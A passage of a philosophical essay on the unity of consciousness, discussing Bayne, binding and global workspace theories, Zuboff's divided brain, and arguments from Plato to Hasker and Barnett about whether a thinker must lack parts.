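Necessarily, whenever a subject is conscious, a single conscious state includes all the conscious states the subject has at that time.

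Bayne calls the all-inclusive state the subject's total conscious state. According to the thesis, there is something it is like to be in this combined state. This goes beyond the trivial point that anyone who is in states A, B and C is in the combined state A-and-B-and-C. The philosopher Susan Hurley discussed the possibility that the thesis could fail, with A experienced together with B, and B together with C, but never A together with C.

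Bayne uses "necessarily" in a weaker sense than the word suggests. He counts subjects by counting human animals, and he claims only that we have no good reason to think a human being's stream of consciousness has ever been divided. He does not claim that this unity follows from the concept of consciousness or even from the laws of nature. New kinds of surgery might divide a stream of consciousness, and other species might already have divided ones. An objector who thinks that a mind could not possibly be divided therefore needs a much stronger thesis than Bayne's.

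In the chapter *Phenomenal Unity*, Bayne proposes that experiences are unified because they are parts of one larger experience. The experience of tasting a strawberry includes experiences of sweetness and tanginess, and is itself part of the person's whole experience at the time.

The philosopher Michael Tye objects that this leads to an infinite regress. If a relation joins two experiences, he argues, the person must experience that relation too, or it would make no difference to what their experience is like. Another relation must then join that experience to the first two, and so on. Bayne replies that having experiences together is a way of having them, not an extra experience. This seems right, since two notes sound different when played at once than when played in turn, even without a third note.

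The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more damaging criticism, that the account explains very little. On some views of parts and wholes, any two things make up a further thing, so one person's smell of coffee and another person's hearing of a trumpet do too. Bayne therefore has to add that the whole must itself be an experience. But it is hard to say what makes it one experience without saying that its parts are experienced together, which is what he set out to explain.

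Bayne also thinks that the total experience is more fundamental than its parts, which don't exist before it the way bricks exist before a house. If he is right, nobody could build a mind by making separate experiences and then assembling them. But people who want to emulate brains plan to copy neurons, not experiences, and Bayne's view leaves open whether copying neurons would produce a total experience.

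### What a list of notes leaves out

Vallicella uses the melody Do-Re-Mi to show that hearing a tune takes more than hearing each of its notes. If Tom hears Do, Dick hears Re and Harry hears Mi, nobody has heard the melody. One person who has all three hearings merely one after another doesn't hear it either, because the last is a hearing of Mi alone. The listener has to be aware of the intervals, the steps in pitch from note to note. So while hearing Mi, the listener must somehow remain aware of the earlier hearings as just past. The philosopher Edmund Husserl called this retention.

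In C major, the tune Do-Re-Mi is C, D, E. In F sharp major, it is F sharp, G sharp, A sharp. The two versions share no notes, but they sound like the same tune because their intervals are the same, each rising by two semitones and then by two more.

Vallicella's other musical example is a C major chord (C, E, G) followed by a C minor chord (C, E flat, G). To hear the first chord as major, a listener must hear how its three simultaneous notes are related. The middle note is four semitones above the bottom one in the major chord and three in the minor chord. To hear the change from major to minor, the listener must also retain the first chord while hearing the second. Hearing the change therefore requires unity both at a time and over time.

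A list of separate hearings leaves out any awareness of how the notes are related. It describes a collection, and would be just as accurate if the hearings were divided among three people. Hearing a melody requires that awareness, so a mind that hears melodies must be at least a structure.

But a structure has parts. A simple electronic device could store each pitch, subtract it from the next one and keep the results. After Do-Re-Mi it would hold the numbers 2 and 2, in semitones, whatever the key. The device presumably hears nothing, but its final state depends on all three notes and how they are related. A thing made of parts can therefore register a melody's intervals, although hearing the melody may require more.

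Vallicella's own account of the chord fits this better than his conclusion does. He writes that the whole of his present consciousness is made up of "part-consciousnesses", although it is more than their sum. Earlier in the same essay he calls the unity of consciousness simple, but nothing made up of parts is simple in the technical sense. He could reply that whatever unifies the experience has no parts, even though the experience does, but the musical examples give no reason to believe that.

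William James thought a moment of consciousness was a single experience with complicated content, and that it contained no smaller experiences. Even if he was right, the thing that has the experience could have parts, just as a pond made of many molecules can have a single ripple.

Roelofs also distinguishes the claim that a subject cannot have parts from the weaker claim that it cannot have other subjects as parts. A conscious brain made of unconscious neurons would be a counterexample only to the stronger claim. Dividing an experience into parts also does not mean dividing its subject. People can speak of the visual part of their experience without supposing that somebody inside them has only that part.

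### Binding features into objects

Suppose you see a red square beside a blue circle. Different groups of neurons in your visual system respond to colour and to shape, so the groups for red, blue, square and circle are all active. The same groups would be active if the square were blue and the circle red. The binding problem is to explain how the brain tells these scenes apart.

One proposal is that neurons responding to the same object fire in step. *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* (2022) traces this idea to Milner and von der Malsburg, and credits Singer and co-workers with developing it into the binding-by-synchrony hypothesis. The hypothesis drew on 1980s recordings from awake kittens. According to *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex* (2021), neurons up to 7 millimetres apart in the visual cortex synchronised their spikes to within milliseconds when the kittens saw a continuous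 contour.

For example, the neurons for red and square might fire at 0, 25 and 50 milliseconds, and those for blue and circle at 12, 37 and 62. A neuron that receives all these signals but fires only when some arrive almost together would respond to red with square and never to red with circle.

Other researchers doubt that brains rely on such precise timing. *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination* (2026) points out that theories based on fast gamma rhythms do not easily explain why activity in different brain areas is only weakly coordinated, or why the frequencies vary between species. Evidence that the rhythms cause anything is also weak. The paper favours an alternative in which neurons that represent features of the same object raise their firing rates. Their signals then add up in the neurons that receive them, without having to arrive at exactly the same time.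 This would presumably work best for one object at a time, because raising the rates of all four groups at once would bring back the original confusion.

Either mechanism could explain how someone can report a red square and not a blue one. Bayne and Chalmers treat this as a separate problem from explaining why people experience the colour and the shape together. Binding also cannot explain why someone experiences a toothache and a song together, since nobody experiences those as one object. Bayne notes that people with visual agnosia, who may fail to bind features into objects, still experience the features together. So binding at best explains objectual unity, the unity of experiences of a single object.

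### Broadcasting information through the brain

Global workspace theory, which Schwitzgebel considers probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness, offers a mechanism that applies to more than single objects. On this theory, many specialised processes, such as recognising faces, locating sounds or planning a grasp, run in the brain at once without being conscious. Their results compete for a workspace of limited capacity, and the brain broadcasts the winning results to the other processes. Memory, speech and planning can then all use the same information, and according to the theory, this wide availability makes the information conscious.

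This explains access unity well. If the sight of flames and the smell of smoke both reach the workspace, the person can mention both in one sentence and decide to open a window. The workspace can have many parts spread across the brain, because connections between distant areas can broadcast the information.

The psychologist Bernard Baars, who proposed the theory, defined the unity of consciousness as the claim that experience is limited to one consistent content at a time. Bayne thinks this claim is false and gives the Müller-Lyer illusion as a counterexample. In the illusion, two lines of equal length, one with arrowheads pointing outwards and the other with arrowheads pointing inwards, look unequal. Somebody who has measured the lines still sees them as unequal while consciously judging that they are equal.

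Whether a workspace also explains phenomenal unity depends partly on how Sperling's experiment is interpreted. A functionalist can say that experiencing things together is simply having them available together. This seems false if people experienced all twelve letters in detail, because they could not report them all. But if they experienced a vague grid with a few clear letters, their experience matches what they could report fairly well. The experiment does not show which happened.

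### Dennett on time and place

The philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that experience comes together at any single place or moment. He called the picture of an inner stage where the finished show appears before an audience the "Cartesian theatre".

In 1992, Dennett and the psychologist Marcel Kinsbourne discussed an illusion in which a red spot flashes and, a fraction of a second later, a green spot flashes nearby. People report one moving spot that turns green partway across. But the brain has no information about the green spot until the second flash. It may delay the whole experience until then, or people may first experience a red spot followed by a green one, and the brain then revises their memory. Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that nothing could settle which happens, because there is no finishing line in the brain that a content must cross to become conscious.

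Dennett argued that the brain keeps revising many partial interpretations of events, which he called multiple drafts. What people say they experienced depends on which drafts are influencing speech when somebody asks. He offered this as an explanation of why people describe their lives as a single stream and why events seem to happen in a definite order. Bayne and Chalmers read Dennett as holding that consciousness is often disunified and that much of its apparent unity is an illusion.

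The claim about timing does not depend on the claim about illusion. Bayne accepts that a brain event can happen at one time and represent another, just as a letter written on Friday can describe Monday. So parts of the brain working at different times and places could produce an experience of one orderly scene, but it does not follow that the felt togetherness is an illusion. An objector can reply that hearing a song while feeling a steering wheel is an experience, not just a story someone tells about experiences.

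### Hume's bundle

David Hume described the mind in 1739 as "a bundle of different perceptions". He thought resemblance and causation tie the bundle together. Seeing a friend, for example, can cause a later memory that resembles the sight, and that memory can cause a wish to write to them. Hume compared the mind to a republic, which survives changes in its citizens and even its laws. On this view, the subject is the bundle itself, not something further that owns it. Hume's account is therefore mainly about subject unity and unity over time.

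Vallicella uses the example of hearing a melody to argue against bundle theories, and it does refute the idea that a mind is merely a succession of perceptions. But in Hume's theory, perceptions also affect one another. If hearing Do leaves a trace that affects how Re sounds, and both affect how Mi sounds, then the perceptions form a structure, and the last one can reflect the whole sequence.

It is less clear how causation could explain phenomenal unity. One person's anger can cause another person's fear without anyone experiencing the two together. Hume admitted in an appendix that he could not make his views consistent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that his difficulty may have been that consciousness seems to be more than a bundle of independent perceptions. The contemporary philosopher Barry Dainton adds a basic relation of being experienced together, which he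 thinks nobody can analyse further, but this assumes the missing unity rather than explaining it.

### A brain in separate baths

Binding, broadcasting, the revision of drafts and Hume's causal links all involve parts that affect one another. Zuboff's thought experiment in *The Story of a Brain* (1981) separates a brain's parts, removing these effects but keeping everything else. A rich young man's body is rotting away, so his scientist friends keep his brain in a nutrient bath and give him pleasant experiences by inducing the right patterns of neural firing. Then a drunken watchman falls against the bath and splits the brain in two.

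The scientists consider joining the halves with wires, but the signals would arrive late. Instead, they fit each half with a programmed cartridge that delivers the impulses it would have received from the other half. Cassander, a colleague, worries that the halves no longer affect each other. The others reply that each half is doing exactly what it did before, so the experience must be the same. They then decide that the halves don't need to run on the same day.

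Ten centuries later, each neuron has its own bath and its own attendant. One attendant realises that if connections do not matter, a single neuron can stand in for every other neuron of its type. If order and timing do not matter either, firing one neuron of each type once would produce every possible experience. Another attendant notices that the firings needed for any experience are already happening somewhere in the attendants' heads. All his beliefs, including his belief in neurons, might then belong to an experience produced by an accidental scattering of firings, and the project collapses.

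Blackmon's *Minds and Material Composition* (2010) makes the argument more precise. He first imagines moving one neuron a few inches, and then miles, out of a brain while devices carry its signals back and forth. Delay need not be a problem, because signals travel much faster in optical fibre than in nerves. Nothing important seems to have changed. He then imagines cutting every link between neurons and having a master computer make each one fire on schedule. The computer takes no input from the neurons, so they affect one another no more than the bulbs on a theatre sign do, even though their pattern of activation is unchanged.

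If the pattern is enough for experience, there are far too many minds. Suppose the computer runs a spare for each of ten neurons, and each spare fires at the same times as the original. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to choose one neuron from each pair. Each choice, together with the rest of the brain, forms a different collection with the complete pattern, and so presumably a separate mind having the experience. Neurons in other people's heads could serve as spares too.

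Blackmon also finds it strange to respond by requiring that activation really spread between neurons for a person to be conscious. Suppose the neurons are back in their usual places but the computer still controls them, and it switches off at the moment their normal connections are restored. Every neuron goes on firing exactly as it would have anyway, yet the requirement implies that the person becomes conscious at that instant.

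This is a real problem, but it seems less serious than accepting all those extra minds. Two recordings can fit together so well that they sound like a conversation, although neither speaker ever heard the other. Whether there was a conversation depends on whether one person's words affected the other's, and you can't tell that from the sounds alone. Kanai and Ma's test of intervening on a system's parts would distinguish the two brains, because stopping one neuron would affect the others only in the connected brain.

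None of this proves that causal connection is necessary for experience. Blackmon admits that the overlapping minds are absurd but not contradictory. He tentatively suggests that the signals passing between neurons are part of what has the experience, or even all of it.

The neuroscientists Gidon, Aru and Larkum imagine a similar case in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022), in which every spike in a person's brain is recorded during an experience and then played back into the same neurons. They argue that the possible outcomes challenge the usual assumption that spikes cause consciousness. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025) reports a simulation of such a replay in a simplified model brain that detects a green light.

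If causal connection matters, a complete list of a person's neural firings would leave out something essential to a unified mind. An emulation need not leave it out, because it also reproduces how the neurons affect one another. An ordinary computer running an emulation may look like Blackmon's master computer, since one processor updates all the neurons. But unlike the master computer, it updates each neuron according to the current states of the others.

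### Whether introspection can show that consciousness must be unified

All of this assumes that there is a unity to explain. *Motivating the Unity Thesis*, another chapter of Bayne's book, bases the case for it mostly on introspection, or attending to your own experience. Your present experiences probably seem unified to you, and other people say the same about theirs.

Schwitzgebel thinks introspection is less reliable than this assumes. Some psychologists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries reported that they saw nearly every object double, as one sees a finger held close to the nose, and that most people fail to notice their own double vision. Schwitzgebel finds this very hard to believe, but after reading the literature, most of the graduate students in his seminar came to agree that they saw things this way too.

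He also suspects that introspection gives a biased sample. If some experiences occur apart from the rest and people quickly forget them, everyone will remember a unified stream, just as somebody who meets only the regulars at a masonic lodge might conclude that everyone is a freemason. Introspection might even create the unity people find, by bringing together experiences that were separate until the person attended to them.

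Bayne compares this last worry to wondering whether a refrigerator light is always on, when opening the door to check switches it on. He thinks the mechanisms of introspection probably developed later than those that unify experience, so that creatures unable to introspect could also have unified experiences, but he admits that this is a hunch. Unity might depend on working memory, the ability to keep a few things in mind for a short time. Unity would then be most likely to fail in delirium, dreaming and similar states, when introspection is also least trustworthy. Bayne considers this the most serious challenge to his argument and calls the case from introspection "far from decisive".

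Another argument is that the concept of consciousness includes unity, as the concept of a bachelor includes being unmarried. Schwitzgebel replies that people who cannot imagine a disunified experience may be trying to imagine it in the wrong way. A child who thinks that imagining a number means picturing that many beans will find negative numbers unimaginable. Similarly, anyone who tries to picture a partly disunified experience as one vivid scene will fail, because they are trying to picture it as unified.

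Despite these doubts, it is still reasonable to believe that an alert adult's experiences are normally unified. The doubts are a stronger objection to the claim that a mind must be unified. Introspection is an even poorer guide to whether a mind has parts. Descartes reported that he could not distinguish any parts in himself, but nobody can detect their own neurons by introspection either.

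## The argument that only something without parts can think

Introspection is a poor guide to whether a mind has parts, so philosophers who believe it has none have tried to prove this by reasoning. They start from a thought with several elements, such as that lemons are sourer than plums. If one person thinks about lemons and another thinks about plums, nobody has compared the two fruits. A single thinker has to grasp both fruits and the difference between them.

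1. Some thinker grasps the whole thought that lemons are sourer than plums.
2. Suppose the thinker has parts. Then every part has the whole thought, or each part has a piece of it, or only one part has it.
3. If every part has the whole thought, there are many thinkers where there should be one.
4. If each part has only a piece, one part thinks of lemons and another of plums, and nothing compares them.
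5. If only one part has the thought, that part is the real thinker, and the same question arises about its own parts. The questions stop only at something that has none.
6. So the thinker has no parts.

The argument doesn't depend on any facts about neurons or matter, so it counts equally against a thinking brain, a thinking computer and a ghost with separate parts. To conclude that the thinker is not physical, one has to add the premise that no physical thing without parts can think. This premise seems fairly safe, because even though electrons may have no parts, it is hard to believe that a single electron in your head sees, hears and remembers everything you do.

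Step 2 is less safe because it omits the possibility that the whole thinker has the thought even though no part has the thought or any piece of it. Much of the argument's history is a dispute about whether its defenders can rule this out.

### Plato's soldiers, Leibniz's mill and James's sentence

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates remarks that it would be strange if our senses sat inside us like the soldiers in the wooden horse at Troy, without coming together in anything. We see colours and hear sounds, but we cannot learn by sight or hearing alone that a colour and a sound are different. Something must have access to both, and Theaetetus says that it is the soul. This is a good reason to think that sight and hearing supply information to the same thing. But that thing could be a large region of the brain, and Socrates does not argue in this passage that it has no parts.

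Plato comes closer to the full argument in the *Phaedo*, which *Clarke, Collins and Compounds* (Attfield, 1977) treats as an ancestor of later versions. Socrates holds there that the soul is not composite and so does not naturally fall apart. His friend Simmias suggests that it may be like the tuning of a lyre, which depends on the strings and the wood. Socrates persuades him that a composite thing can only be in the state its elements are in. This principle would rule out the possibility that step 2 omits.

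In his Sixth Meditation, Descartes gives two more reasons to think that the mind has no parts. He says that losing a foot takes nothing away from the mind, and that willing, sensing and understanding are not parts of it, since the same mind does all three. Both reasons give his conclusion only weak support. Feet aren't involved in thinking, and damage to the brain, which is, can take a great deal away from a mind. One thing can also do several jobs and still have parts, as a car both steers and brakes.

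In *The Simplicity of the Soul*, Bennett (1967) takes Descartes's deeper point to be that no mind could divide. He imagines that Smith's body splits in two, that each half grows into a complete body, and that both of the resulting people remember Smith's life. A follower of Descartes might say that Smith can imagine becoming only one of them, so his mind must have gone with one half. But suppose both people wake up thinking that Descartes was right, because each finds it clear that he is Smith. Their agreement would count against Descartes. The limits of what a person can imagine about their own future do not show which divisions are possible.

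Leibniz asks us to imagine a thinking, perceiving machine enlarged until we could walk around inside it, as in a mill. We would find parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. He concludes that perception belongs to a simple substance, one without parts, and not to a machine. His argument can be read as an objection to mechanism, which would make it similar to Chalmers's argument that structure and function cannot explain experience. William Hasker, in a chapter of Koons and Bealer's *The Waning of Materialism* (2010), thinks the real difficulty is that the machine has many parts. He argues that replacing the levers with transistors or neurons would not help, because a complex conscious state cannot be spread over many things.

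The visit to the mill is weak evidence for either conclusion. Someone who walked through a giant chess computer would see switches opening and closing, but nothing that looked like a plan to capture the queen. To find the plan, the visitor would have to work out what the switches were doing together. Experience may or may not be hidden in the same way, but a visitor's failure to see it among the parts does not show that the whole machine lacks it.

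William James gave the best-known illustration in 1890. Twelve people are each given one word of a twelve-word sentence, and each thinks hard about that word. However close together they stand, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. James was attacking the theory that a mind is a sum of smaller minds, and his example works well against it. But the twelve people are only a collection, because nothing passes between them. Neurons constantly affect one another, so a brain is a structure, and the example does not show what a structure can do.

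James allowed that if a hundred feelings came together, a hundred-and-first might arise that belonged to the group, perhaps because of some curious physical law. But it would be a new fact, distinct from the original hundred feelings. He also thought that psychologists didn't need to assume a soul that does the thinking, since they could treat the passing thought itself as the thinker.

### Clarke and Collins on what a whole can do

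The longest dispute about the omitted possibility was between Samuel Clarke, an English clergyman who defended Newton's physics, and Anthony Collins, a freethinker who had been close to John Locke. Their published exchange, from 1706 to 1708, ran to over 400 pages. As Attfield reconstructs it, Clarke's main premise was that the qualities of a composite thing are the sum or result of qualities of the same sort in its parts. The weight of a horse and cart, for example, is the weight of the horse plus the weight of the cart. On this premise, if a brain were conscious, its consciousness would have to result from something like consciousness in its particles, and each of us would be a collection of little thinkers.

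Clarke had to explain away apparent exceptions to his rule that matter has no quality of a kind that its parts lack. He accepted that size, shape and motion really belong to matter, and thought that they all fit the rule. He argued that colours and tastes are effects in the perceiver's mind, that powers such as magnetism are only names for motions, and that gravity results from continual action by God.

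Collins replied that Clarke was arguing from ignorance, because matter might have powers other than size and motion even if no one had found any. In a 1707 passage that Barham and Keck reprint in *Does Matter Think?*, he suggests that parts with different powers could unite to produce a power unlike any of theirs. The parts of something sweet, for example, may taste sweet only when they are together. Similarly, the particles of a brain might contribute to thinking without being conscious themselves.

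He also pointed out that a round body need not have round parts. Clarke answered that an arc of a circle obeys the same formula as the whole circle. With the centre at the origin, every point on either satisfies

x² + y² = r²,

where r is the radius. So the roundness of the whole is of the same kind as the curvature of its parts. But the circle also encloses an area, πr², and an arc on its own encloses nothing. Clarke could say that this too results from the arcs and their arrangement. That is true, but it means that a whole can have a feature which no part has to any degree.

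Collins made his position harder to defend by granting that a whole's qualities are of the same broad kind as its parts' qualities. He therefore had to say that consciousness was a kind of motion, just as roundness is a kind of shape. Clarke asked how motion, which contains no thought, could add up to thinking, and Collins had no good answer. Attfield concludes that Collins's case must have looked weak to readers who shared the physics of the day.

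Clarke believed that whatever exists must be somewhere, so he thought the soul took up space. Collins pointed out that something spread out in space has a left half and a right half, which God at least could separate. By Clarke's own standard, then, the soul could not think either. Clarke replied that the soul could be extended but indivisible, as space is. But if something extended can be indivisible, God could presumably make indivisible matter, and Clarke's argument would no longer show that such matter cannot think.

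### Kant on the "Achilles" of arguments about the soul

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant calls this argument the Achilles of all such inferences about the soul, after the greatest of the Greek warriors, because it seems to withstand even the closest examination. He discusses it as the second of four "paralogisms", faulty arguments that he thought arise naturally from human reason.

In Kant's reconstruction, several things acting together can produce an external effect, as when the motions of a body's parts make up the body's motion. A thought is different because it is internal to the one who has it. If different beings each have a single word of a verse, the words never make up a thought of the whole verse. So a thought can belong only to a substance that is not made up of others.

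The crucial premise is that many ideas can form one thought only if the thinker is absolutely one. Kant argues that nobody can establish this premise, and he considers three ways of trying.

The first way to defend the claim that only something without parts can think is to show that it is true by definition. But the claim can be denied without contradiction. A thought made up of many ideas has what Kant calls a collective unity, and nothing in the concepts rules out that this unity comes from several substances acting together, as the motion of a body does.

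The second is to show that the premise is a substantive claim about the world and that we can know it without relying on experience. Kant believed there were truths of this sort, such as the principle that every event has a cause. He thought we could know them only because they state conditions for experiencing objects at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant* explains that the premise about thinkers does not follow from any of these conditions.

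Experience can't establish it either. We learn from experience how things are and not how they must be, and nobody comes across absolute unity in experience.

The encyclopedia compares Kant's position with functionalism, since he allows that different kinds of underlying thing might produce the same unified thought. But he claims less than a functionalist does. He says only that no one has shown it to be impossible for several substances to share a thought, which is enough to defeat a supposed proof that they can't. He doesn't explain how they could share one or say that they ever do.

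Kant also explains why the argument is so convincing. To imagine another thinking being, I have to put myself in its place and imagine thinking its thoughts. I can suppose that the parts of a thought are distributed among many subjects, but I can't distribute the "I" in "I think" among them. I then mistake this fact about how I represent thinkers for a fact about thinkers themselves.

According to Kant, the "I" seems simple because it has no content. It refers to whoever is thinking without describing them. A map of Europe can show Paris as a dot with no streets, even though Paris has many. Similarly, the thought "I" could be simple whether it refers to an immaterial soul, a brain or something else.

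As Bennett puts it, to regard something as composite I must bring its parts together in my mind and judge that they belong to one whole. However many parts I consider, I am always the one doing the judging, so I never find myself among them. This explains why I can't view myself as composite from the inside, but it does not show that I have no parts.

Kant thought that even a proof that the soul is simple would not serve its main purpose of distinguishing the soul from matter and so protecting it from decay. He held that bodies in space are only the way unknown things appear to us. Whatever lies behind the appearance of a body might be simple, and might think. In that case we could drop the claim that souls think and go back to saying that people do. This last argument depends on Kant's view of space, but the earlier ones do not.

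Thiel (2019), in *Priestley and Kant on materialism*, argues that Kant was consistently agnostic rather than a materialist, and thought that materialists and believers in an immaterial soul both claimed knowledge that nobody could have.

### A single subject that lasts for a moment

Galen Strawson tries to save part of the conclusion in *Fundamental Singleness* (Strawson 2010). He argues that experiences certainly exist and that an experience needs someone or something to have it. While a person is grasping a thought, everything in the experience belongs to a single point of view, so at that moment a subject exists with the strongest kind of unity anything could have. He even suggests that the subject and the experience may be the same thing.

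Strawson's conclusion is much weaker than the one Descartes wanted. Strawson's subject need only last for a "living moment", which he takes to be much shorter than a third of a second. He also allows that one human being might contain more than one subject at a time. He is a materialist and agrees with Kant that the argument does not show that the subject is immaterial or immortal.

It is also unclear whether a unity of this sort rules out parts. A handshake is a single event that you cannot divide into a smaller handshake for each person, but it still takes two hands. An experience might likewise be a single event that many neurons produce together. Strawson's argument therefore gives little support to the claim that nobody could copy a mind by copying its parts.

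### Hasker's modern version

Hasker presents the argument against materialism in eight steps, which are roughly these.

1. A person is aware of their visual field as a unity, meaning that a single subject experiences all of it at once.
2. Only something that functions as a whole, and not as a system of parts, could do this.
3. So the subject functions as a whole.
4. The brain, the nervous system and the body are nothing more than physical parts organised in a certain way.
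5. So they can function only as systems of parts.
6. So the subject is not the brain, the nervous system or the body.
7. If the subject is none of these, it either is a non-physical mind or contains one.
8. So the subject either is a soul or contains one.

His defence of premise 2 is a version of the general argument. Even the experience of looking around a room contains more information than a single neuron could encode. If many neurons each encode a little of it, he asks, which physical thing is aware of the whole? He does not think research on binding can answer this. Neuroscientists may discover how the brain combines information about the colour and shape of a red square, but he regards that as an engineering problem, separate from the question of how a complicated physical object could have one unified experience.

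Hasker expects materialists to reject premise 4 and claim that a brain is more than its organised parts. But they may not need to, because "functions as a whole" has two meanings. In the weak sense, something functions as a whole if it does things that depend on all its parts working together. A brain can do that, so step 5 is false in this sense. In the strong sense, something functions as a whole only if its activity does not consist in the activities of parts at all. Step 5 is then true, but premise 2 becomes the claim that nothing with parts can have a unified experience, which is what Hasker has to prove.

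Hasker also asks which physical thing is aware of the whole. One obvious answer is the brain or the person. He finds this implausible because no part of the brain could be aware of everything, but that is a reason to reject the answer only if a whole cannot do what none of its parts can.

### What a system can do that its parts cannot

A small network shows that a whole can do such things. Its model neurons, of the kind McCulloch and Pitts introduced, fire if enough excitatory inputs are active and no inhibitory input is. Suppose A and B are two input signals.

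- Neuron C fires if A is active and B is not.
- Neuron D fires if B is active and A is not.
- Neuron E fires if C or D fires.

E therefore fires when exactly one of A and B is active. No single neuron of this type could do this with A and B as its inputs. If both inputs excite it and either alone is enough to make it fire, both together will too. If one of them inhibits it, it stays silent whenever that input is active, even when the other input is not.

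The ability to pick out exactly one active signal belongs to the three neurons connected in this way. If E alone recognised the pattern, the network would fall under step 5 of the general argument. But all E does is fire when at least one of its own inputs is active, and it would do the same in a network that computed something quite different.

Two principles are easy to confuse. The first is that a whole has no abilities except sums of the same abilities in its parts. The network is a counterexample. The second is that the features of a whole consist in the features of its parts and the relations among them. The network satisfies this one, since anybody who knows what C, D and E do and how they are connected can work out the result. *Emergent Dualism and Personal Origin* attributes a version of the second principle to Hasker. But that principle rules out a conscious brain only if consciousness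 could never consist in the features of parts and the relations among them.

Attfield rejects even the second principle. He argues that an object could, without contradiction, have all the parts of a clock, arranged as in a clock, and still be unable to tell the time. He is right if we ignore the laws of nature, but given those laws, the behaviour of the springs and wheels determines whether the hands will keep time. Clocks therefore give us little reason to believe that any whole has powers beyond what its parts and their relations determine.

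The physicalist reply to Hasker succeeds if the first principle is false. Joseph Priestley, the chemist and clergyman, gave this reply in the 1770s. As Thiel describes it, Priestley agreed that each of us is one conscious being, but denied that a conscious whole must have conscious parts. A nervous system can be one system, just as an atom is one atom. He also thought that the complexity of consciousness was evidence against a subject without parts, because consciousness would need an equally complex system to support it. Uzgalis adds that later discoveries in chemistry and biology, from molecules to organs, have shown how much depends on organisation.

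Dualists can reply that all these examples concern what a system does. The network sends a signal and the clock moves its hands, and we can trace both results back to what the parts do. Rickabaugh (2018), in *Against Emergent Dualism*, repeats the philosopher Dallas Willard's complaint that no comparable explanation exists for consciousness. Scientists can explain how molecules make ice solid, but they have found only that certain brain states and experiences occur together.

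This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks the examples of clocks and ice explain consciousness. But like the knowledge argument, it does not depend on unity. The dualist now relies on the claim that physical descriptions leave out experience, and no longer uses the many-part thought about lemons and plums.

Unity is a harder problem for people who think that every neuron or particle has a tiny experience of its own. They have to explain how many small experiences become one large one, and James's sentence shows that putting the experiencers side by side is not enough. A physicalist who believes that neurons have no experiences can avoid this problem.

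A position between ordinary physicalism and belief in a soul is that a brain or an animal might have consciousness as a basic power, one that does not follow from the physical features of its parts. Hasker notes that Timothy O'Connor defends a view like this. Hasker argues that anyone who accepts new basic powers has already given up mainstream physicalism, and might as well accept a new substance too. But adding a new power to an existing thing is a smaller step than adding a new thing that has new powers. If the animal itself can have the power, it is hard to see why a soul would be needed.

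### A self that the brain generates

Hasker's theory, emergent dualism, is that a brain with the right organisation generates a single non-physical self. He compares this to the way a magnet generates a magnetic field. The self can then affect the brain in ways that the known laws of physics do not describe. Unlike Descartes, Hasker does not believe in a soul that exists independently of the body. He is impressed by how much our experience depends on particular regions of the brain, and thinks that Descartes's followers have never explained this well.

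The comparison with a field raises the question of whether the self is simple. Rickabaugh, himself a dualist, quotes Hasker as saying in one place that the self could be divided, for instance if the brain were, and in another that it is a simple substance and cannot be divided. If the self is indivisible, Hasker has to explain what happens to it when the brain that produces it is divided. If it can be divided, he has conceded that a unified subject need not be indivisible, and a materialist will ask why the subject could not be a brain. Clarke faced much the same choice when Collins asked about a soul that took up space.

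Rickabaugh also asks how many selves a brain would generate. A human brain contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms. If you ignore any one of them, the rest are still organised enough to be a brain. So there seem to be about 10²⁶ slightly smaller brains inside each brain, and each ought to generate a self. Dean Zimmerman, who is sympathetic to Hasker's theory, suggests that these overlapping groups of atoms might jointly support a single self. This is coherent, but the theory needs it as an extra law to get the right number of people.

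A related puzzle is when the self first appears. If a developing brain generates a self once it is complex enough, then at some point adding a single particle must bring a new substance into existence. Rickabaugh finds it incredible that one particle in the right place could do this. But many physical changes have sharp thresholds, so this puzzle seems less serious than the problem of too many selves.

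Emergent dualism also does little to support the objection to copying minds. If brains generate selves by a law of nature, an exact physical duplicate of your brain should generate a self too. *Emergent Dualism and Personal Origin* argues that on Hasker's theory each self could come only from the particular particles that produced it, since two brains in different places would produce two different selves. The duplicate would then have its own self, exactly like yours. Whether a silicon emulation would have a self depends on whether silicon can generate one, which we cannot learn from the unity of experience.

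### Whether a simple soul explains unity

Even if the argument succeeds and each of us has a simple soul, lacking parts is not enough for unified experience. Electrons have no parts, as far as anyone knows, and presumably experience nothing. So a dualist has to explain what about a soul allows it to have many experiences at once, and to have them together.

Having no parts does not guarantee that a subject's conscious states are united. *Emergent Dualism and Personal Origin* reports an argument for this by the philosopher Warren Shrader. A person can hold two beliefs without ever putting them together, and Shrader suggests that a subject could similarly be in two conscious states without being in a single state that combines them. The paper rejects the comparison because experiences are present to the mind in a way that beliefs need not be. That may be right, but then the nature of experience,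 rather than the simplicity of the soul, explains why the two states come together.

A soul without parts must also accommodate complex experiences. When you look at a chessboard, you see 64 squares in different places. *Hume's Reply to the Achilles Argument* interprets David Hume as holding that some mental states, such as images, are spread out in space. He thought it was as hard to explain how an immaterial soul could contain them as to explain how a material one could contain thoughts that take up no space. A dualist can deny that an experience of something extended is itself extended, but a materialist can use the same distinction to deny that an experience of unity must belong to something without parts.

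The soul also has to get its information from the brain, so the binding problem returns. If the brain sends the soul separate signals for colour and shape, the soul still has to put them together correctly. If the brain combines them first, the brain does much of the unifying. Hasker leaves this part to neuroscientists, which is reasonable, but the soul he proposes therefore doesn't explain why anyone sees a red square and a blue circle rather than a blue square and a red circle.

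A dualist may answer that every explanation has to stop somewhere, and that the soul's ability to experience many things together is a basic fact. Basic facts are legitimate, and physicists rely on them too. But if we can accept as basic that things are experienced together, we can equally well suppose that this relation holds among the states of a brain.

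## Why a pair of people does not make a third mind

The argument about comparing lemons with plums did not address the possibility that a whole can think even if none of its parts do. David Barnett, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, tries to rule this out by starting with a whole that plainly has no experiences and asking why.

Suppose you and a friend each pinch your own arm at the same moment and feel exactly similar pains. Nobody thinks that the pair of you feels a third pain. In *You are Simple*, Barnett takes it as given that no pair of conscious beings can itself be conscious, and calls this The Datum. He means that the pair has no experience of its own. We say a house is on fire when only its roof is burning, and perhaps we could likewise say a couple is in pain when one of them is, but the pain would still belong to that person.

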